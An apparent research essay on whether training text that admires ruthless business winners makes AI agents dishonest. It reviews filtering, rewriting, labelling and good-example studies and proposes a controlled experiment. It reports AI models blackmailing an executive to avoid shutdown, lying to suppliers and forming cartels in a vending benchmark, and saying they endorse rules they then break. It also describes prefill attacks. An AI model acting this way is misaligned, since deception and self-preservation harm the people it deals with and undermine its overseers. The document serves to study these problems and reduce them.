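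Only the last column can settle whether praise matters. A base model that invents quotes must have learned how from its corpus, but it could have learned from neutral negotiation guides or from novels that condemn the liar. If a model still lies after post-training, that may be only because something in post-training rewarded the lie. Comparing languages doesn't isolate the effect of praise either, because languages differ in much more than their writers' opinions of tycoons, and the existing results on language and cooperation contradict one another.

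Testing one model under different instructions can't show whether praise for ruthless winners in its pretraining text affected how often it lies. Suppose an agent lies in 40 of every 100 supplier emails when its instructions say "whatever it takes" and in 5 when they ask for an ordinary profit. The instructions clearly matter, but the praise may not. A second model trained on a corpus without the praise might lie just as often under each set of instructions, in which case the praise made no difference. Or it might lie in only 5 emails under both, because it never learned to connect "whatever it takes" with admirable cheats.

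If the second model lies in only 5 emails under either set of instructions, there is no good way to say what percentage of the lies came from the text. Removing either the harsh wording or the praise prevents 35 of the 40 lies, because those 35 occur only when both are present. A company that buys the agent could change the wording, but the developer can't control what every customer writes, so it would have more reason to change the corpus.

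## Changing the training data and measuring the result

A developer who suspects that stories praising cheats have made its agent less honest could remove those stories from the training data, rewrite them to show the victims, or label them so that the model treats them as bad examples. It could also add stories about people who won fairly, or documents that explain why honest dealing matters. Researchers have tried versions of all these remedies, but for problems such as insults, dangerous biology and blackmail rather than admiration for ruthless tycoons.

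Existing filters probably don't remove text that admires ruthless winners. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" material from one model's pretraining corpus. A flattering biography of a tycoon who cheated his partners would pass all of those checks.

### Removing the text

Filtering can keep a model ignorant of a specialised subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents, and in some versions a classifier kept the harmless ones late in training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subject but as well as unfiltered models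 on other tests. They also resisted relearning the subject when trained on up to 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. The method worked better on larger models. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that further training can undo filtering fairly easily in protein models.

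These studies concern knowledge, and the results for character are worse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and taught them to refuse harmful requests. They then trained the models on maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The model pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8% of the requests, compared with 38.8% for the model pretrained on raw web text.

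*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in models that had not yet been post-trained. Of the four models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe in ordinary use. The two teams overlap and used much of the same data, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why removing training data might affect knowledge and character differently. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model can't easily recover them once those documents are removed. Going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to resist it. They present this as speculation, but it fits the results so far.

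If they are right, filtering is a poor remedy for ruthlessness, because admiring a cheat is a matter of character and the tactics are hardly specialised. A model that knows suppliers will match a lower quote can work out that they would also match an invented one.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this kind of inference in an invented world of drugs and their effects. The researchers removed every text that answered the question of which drug would cause a given harm, but kept texts that listed each drug's harmful side effects. The model worked backwards from those lists to the drugs. It gave harmful answers 31% of the time when an attacker supplied the first word of its reply, and 43% of the time after some harmless extra training. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero, but also cut accuracy on ordinary questions from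 73% to 54%. Similarly, a business model trained without any text about suppliers matching quotes would make a poor buyer.

### Rewriting it

Maini and colleagues got better results by putting the harmful text back in a different form. The table shows the results after they added each remedy.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model went along with |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
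| + harmful text, rewritten | 33.6% |
| + refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| + moral lessons | 20.0% |
| + warning tags on harmful text | about 8% |

Each row includes the changes from the row above, so the table doesn't show how well moral lessons or tags would work alone. The tags also make it possible to steer the model's answers away from text it would tag, which may explain part of the last drop.

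One of the rewritten texts began as a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page described the bodies and noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism. The rewrite adds a moral judgement that the original lacked, but the excerpt of it in the paper omits the city, the year and the number of victims.

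Researchers could apply a similar method to the biography of the hotel owner who lied to the only other bidder. They would keep the lie and the profit, drop the word "masterstroke" and add what the other bidder lost. They shouldn't change the ending, because if every cheat in the training data went bankrupt, the model would learn false history, and it might learn to be honest only because cheats get caught. Such a model could start lying as soon as it detected that nobody was checking.

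Rewriting did worse than filtering in Li and colleagues' invented world, where the model trained on rewritten text gave harmful answers 43% and 62% of the time under the same two attacks. The rewrites followed a template that called the harm dangerous, and the model could apparently still learn which drug caused it. Rewriting therefore makes more sense for changing a model's opinion of cheats than for hiding their methods from it.

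Sam and colleagues also varied when they introduced the rewritten text and the other remedies. Before post-training, the safest models under ordinary use had started with safe text alone, with the remedies added after 20% or 60% of training. A test on tycoons should therefore keep the timing the same in every version.

### Labelling it

Labeling the training text lets a developer keep the original. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison on small models with 124 million parameters. The researchers used a classifier to score each sentence of the training text for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on the score. They prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers, and it did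 about as well on general tests.

They also tried filtering, which substantially reduced unwanted text. But when the aim was to avoid personal data or badly formatted code, filtering lowered the model's general ability more than any other method they tried.

Labels also worked well in Li and colleagues' invented world. They trained their model on text with a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each segment, and it learned to label its own answers the same way. It gave harmful answers 7.6% and 2.2% of the time under the two attacks, and its accuracy on ordinary questions was 75%.

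A label can bring out the behaviour it marks. If a model learns to associate the label "ruthless" with invented quotes, a customer who tells it to be ruthless may get them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes this weakness in a related method, which puts a plain-English request for the bad behaviour before each bad example in fine-tuning. The model then behaves better when the request is absent, but any user can type the request and may get the bad behaviour. The paper proposes using a made-up token as the label and removing that token before releasing the model.

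In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote midtraining documents to teach a model the meaning of a made-up token. In the documents, AIs misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode, which the token marks. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice with the token in its instructions. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that skipped the midtraining. However, prompts similar in meaning to the quarantine instructions still brought out bad behaviour, and the benefit didn't reliably carry over from the 120-billion-parameter model to a smaller and a larger one. The plain-English method prevented misconduct at least as well.

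The instruction "do whatever it takes" could easily have the same effect as the label on an agent like those on Vending-Bench. A developer who labels ruthless text should test the agent with that instruction and several paraphrases.

### Adding stories about fair winners

Developers could add stories about fair winners without changing the existing text. The closest evidence on whether this would work comes from training on documents about well-behaved AIs, which had a large effect on Tice and colleagues' small models but little effect on OpenAI's larger one.

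Such stories may not change how a model rates cheats. A model can learn to rate honest caterers as admirable and still rate Dana more favorably when her lie wins the contract than when it doesn't. But the stories could make an agent more honest by giving it a better character to imitate when it runs a business.

The simplest way to upsample is to repeat existing stories, but developers remove duplicates because repetition encourages a model to memorise text. Newly written stories would avoid this. Some should be about people who lose money by staying honest. If honesty is always profitable in the stories, the model learns that honesty is a good way to make money, and an agent may stop being honest when it notices that honesty isn't profitable.

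### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has given the most detailed public account of using training data as a remedy. In one of its tests, Claude manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut Claude down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

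In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour. Training meant to make Claude behave well might have rewarded blackmail by accident, training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have had a gap. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. They think that when the model was given an email account and faced a threat, it took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

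The Next Web quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and adds that this explanation may be incomplete. Anthropic's success in fixing the problem doesn't confirm the explanation, because good examples could outweigh a bad habit from any source. Removing text about evil AIs from the corpus would be a more direct test. Tice and colleagues came close to doing this, and the model trained on their filtered corpus chose fewer bad actions, but their filter also removed most of the text about good AIs.

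In their first attempt to reduce misbehavior, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal unethically. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI declined to do so. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

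| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct alone | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| Good conduct with reasons, more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct removed only about a third of the misconduct, even though every example showed the AI turning down a temptation much like those in the tests. To get examples that included reasons, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, for instance that it was deeply opposed to deception, and deleted those instructions before training. In the new responses, the AI more often discussed why the unethical option was wrong instead of ignoring it.

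In the "difficult advice" data, the person has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and says the decision should involve operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators. These conversations look very little like the blackmail test, but 3 million tokens of them worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled it.

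Training on advice did little unless the advice was carefully reasoned. In the last step of producing this data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

The researchers also trained base models on synthetic documents before teaching them to chat. Some documents discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts, and others were stories about admirable AIs. Training on both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling an ordinary awkward conversation and narrated its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The 19% rate is still high, but these models had received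 only light chat training.

Training on scenarios like the tests may teach a model only to pass the tests, so Anthropic also checked its models with a broader automated assessment of misconduct. The model trained on 3 million tokens of difficult advice scored best on overall misconduct, ahead of both models trained on scenarios like the tests. The same problem appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

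To test whether the benefit would last, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning. The versions trained on constitution documents stayed ahead on the blackmail tests, on questions about the constitution and on a lighter version of the broad assessment. But the reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make Claude harmless, and an agent trained on tasks scored on profit is under very different pressure. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it.

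### From blackmail to business

Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5. Two of those models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, lied to suppliers and colluded on Vending-Bench. They might have behaved worse without the training, which ended blackmail but did not make them honest in business.

This isn't very surprising, because a model that has learned not to threaten an executive with his secrets has had little training in telling a wholesaler the truth about a quote. Anthropic could write difficult-advice examples about business, such as a café owner asking whether to mention an offer she never received, then train a model on them and test it on Vending-Bench. At 3 million tokens, this would be one of the cheapest experiments to run.

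In one test described in an appendix to *Teaching Claude Why*, researchers instructed the model to "stop at nothing" and do "whatever it takes". The model behaved worse with this instruction, but training it on good responses with the instruction placed in front of them reduced misconduct more than training on the responses alone. Vending-Bench's instructions use almost the same words, so examples of honest trading under such instructions might be especially useful training data.

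The best evidence on commercial motives comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who always hire the cheapest crew, and another described dispatchers who follow a charter that spreads work fairly among qualified crews and never mentions cost. The researchers midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on each set, using 190 million tokens, and then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required.

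When the two motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents determined how each model generalized from the same examples. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which profit took priority over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It also became more sensitive to price, following the charter less often as the fair crew got more expensive.

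In ordinary conversation, the model endorsed the charter about as much as before, so talking to it would not have revealed the change. Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' effect. In one version, another model trained on documents about the charter followed it only 8 percentage points more often than one that wasn't, and both usually chose the cheapest crew. Some models that reasoned before answering quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

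Hiring the cheapest crew isn't ruthless in itself, and the researchers trained most of their models only once. Even so, the result suggests that a few later examples in which profit comes first could undo the effect of training an agent on better stories. The result also counts against the tycoon theory, because the profit model was fragile too. When 2% of its examples favoured the charter, it chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time.

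### What the remedies would cost

An agent that can't recognise a swindle is easy to cheat. In Vending-Bench, Opus 4.8 lost thousands of dollars to fraudulent suppliers. Nobody has shown that a lack of stories about con men caused this, but removing such stories from the training data is unlikely to help.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that leaving out abusive text had a similar drawback. They trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic writing. Before post-training, the model with 10% of its text from 4chan also wrote more toxic text, scoring 50 out of 100 compared with 41 for the clean model. After post-training on preferred answers, its score fell to 27, while the clean model's fell only to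 39.

Some exposure to bad text therefore made the bad behaviour easier to remove. The researchers trained only two models for each mixture, and the finding may not carry over to ruthlessness, because a swindle is much harder to spot than an insult. If it does, a model trained without text about ruthless winners might be easier to deceive and harder to correct.

Filtering would also remove a lot of text that nobody objects to. In the invented audit described earlier, the classifier flagged 200 passages, but narrators praised a ruthless winner in only 48 of them. Deleting all 200 would remove 152 passages without such praise, including any by critics such as Ida Tarbell. If narrators also praised 40% of the winners the classifier missed, another 48 passages with such praise would stay in the training data. Labeling and rewriting would rely on the same classifier, but its mistakes would do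 less damage because the passage survives in some form.

Someone also has to decide what counts as ruthless. A union that shuts a factory until its members get a raise is using coercion on one view and bargaining fairly on another. A developer that treats every hard bargain as ruthless will train a model that is timid as a buyer. The developer may also have a stake in the definition, since it competes with some of the companies described in its training data. Publishing the definition and a sample of borderline decisions would let outsiders object. Maini and colleagues propose a similar "report card" that shows how much harmful content a dataset contains.

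### The missing experiment

To find out whether praise for ruthless winners matters, a researcher could train models on five versions of the same corpus.

| Version | Text about winners | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | As found | How do models behave now? |
| Filtered | No ruthless winners | Does the existing text matter? |
| Rewritten | Same lies and profits, but with victims and a critical narrator | Does the narrator's opinion matter? |
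| More fair winners | Extra stories of honest success | Do good examples help? |
| More ruthless winners | Extra admiring stories of cheats | Does a large dose have any effect? |

Every version should have the same number of tokens and the same share of business writing and fiction. In the filtered version, stories about other people in business would replace the deleted ones. The extra stories in the last two versions would replace unrelated business writing and fiction. They could make up 1% of the text, the share that affected models in earlier experiments with synthetic documents.

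A model would write the new passages in the rewritten version, and its style might affect the results as much as the criticism does. A sixth version could control for this by having the same model paraphrase the original passages without changing the narrator's opinion.

All the models would then get the same post-training, using examples and reinforcement learning. Given Baines and colleagues' results, the researcher should also repeat this with 2% of the examples favouring profit over honesty, because a remedy that works only with perfect post-training is not much use to a commercial developer.

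The tests would measure approval with the four stories about Dana. To measure conduct, they would have the models negotiate with suppliers and sell against competitors they can message. Scorers who don't know which model is which would count false quotes and cartels. The researcher should also record profits, messages sent and losses to fraudulent suppliers, because a model that never messages anyone will form no cartels even if it hasn't become more honest.

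Suppose agents trained on the unchanged corpus form cartels in 40% of runs and the researcher wants to detect a fall to 25%. The researcher would need about 152 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting it (149 by the simpler formula given earlier). With twelve runs per version, the number Andon Labs used to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, the researcher would detect it only about one time in eight. Comparing four altered versions with the unchanged one also creates four chances of a false alarm, and a standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 216 runs per version.

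But more runs aren't enough, because two models trained on the same text can behave differently by chance. Suppose the true cartel rates of such models have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the researcher trains one model per version, runs each 152 times and ignores this variation, two identical corpora will appear to differ about 22% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Running the same two models thousands of times would make such false differences more common, because it would measure the chance difference between the models more precisely.

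Training several models on each version would solve this. With the same 5-point variation, about seven models per version and 40 runs per model would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the fall in a single comparison. That means training 35 models. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took 20,000 hours of computing, so 35 would take 700,000 hours, and their models were too small to work as agents.

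A cheaper first step is to midtrain copies of an existing base model, one large enough to run a simulated business, on extra stories. This can test the effect of the large dose of admiring stories, but not of filtering, because the model has already been trained on stories about tycoons. If even that dose doesn't make the model lie or form cartels more often after realistic post-training, the much smaller amount in an ordinary corpus is unlikely to be the main cause, and the developer would do better to spend the money on post-training. If it does, the full experiment is worth its cost.
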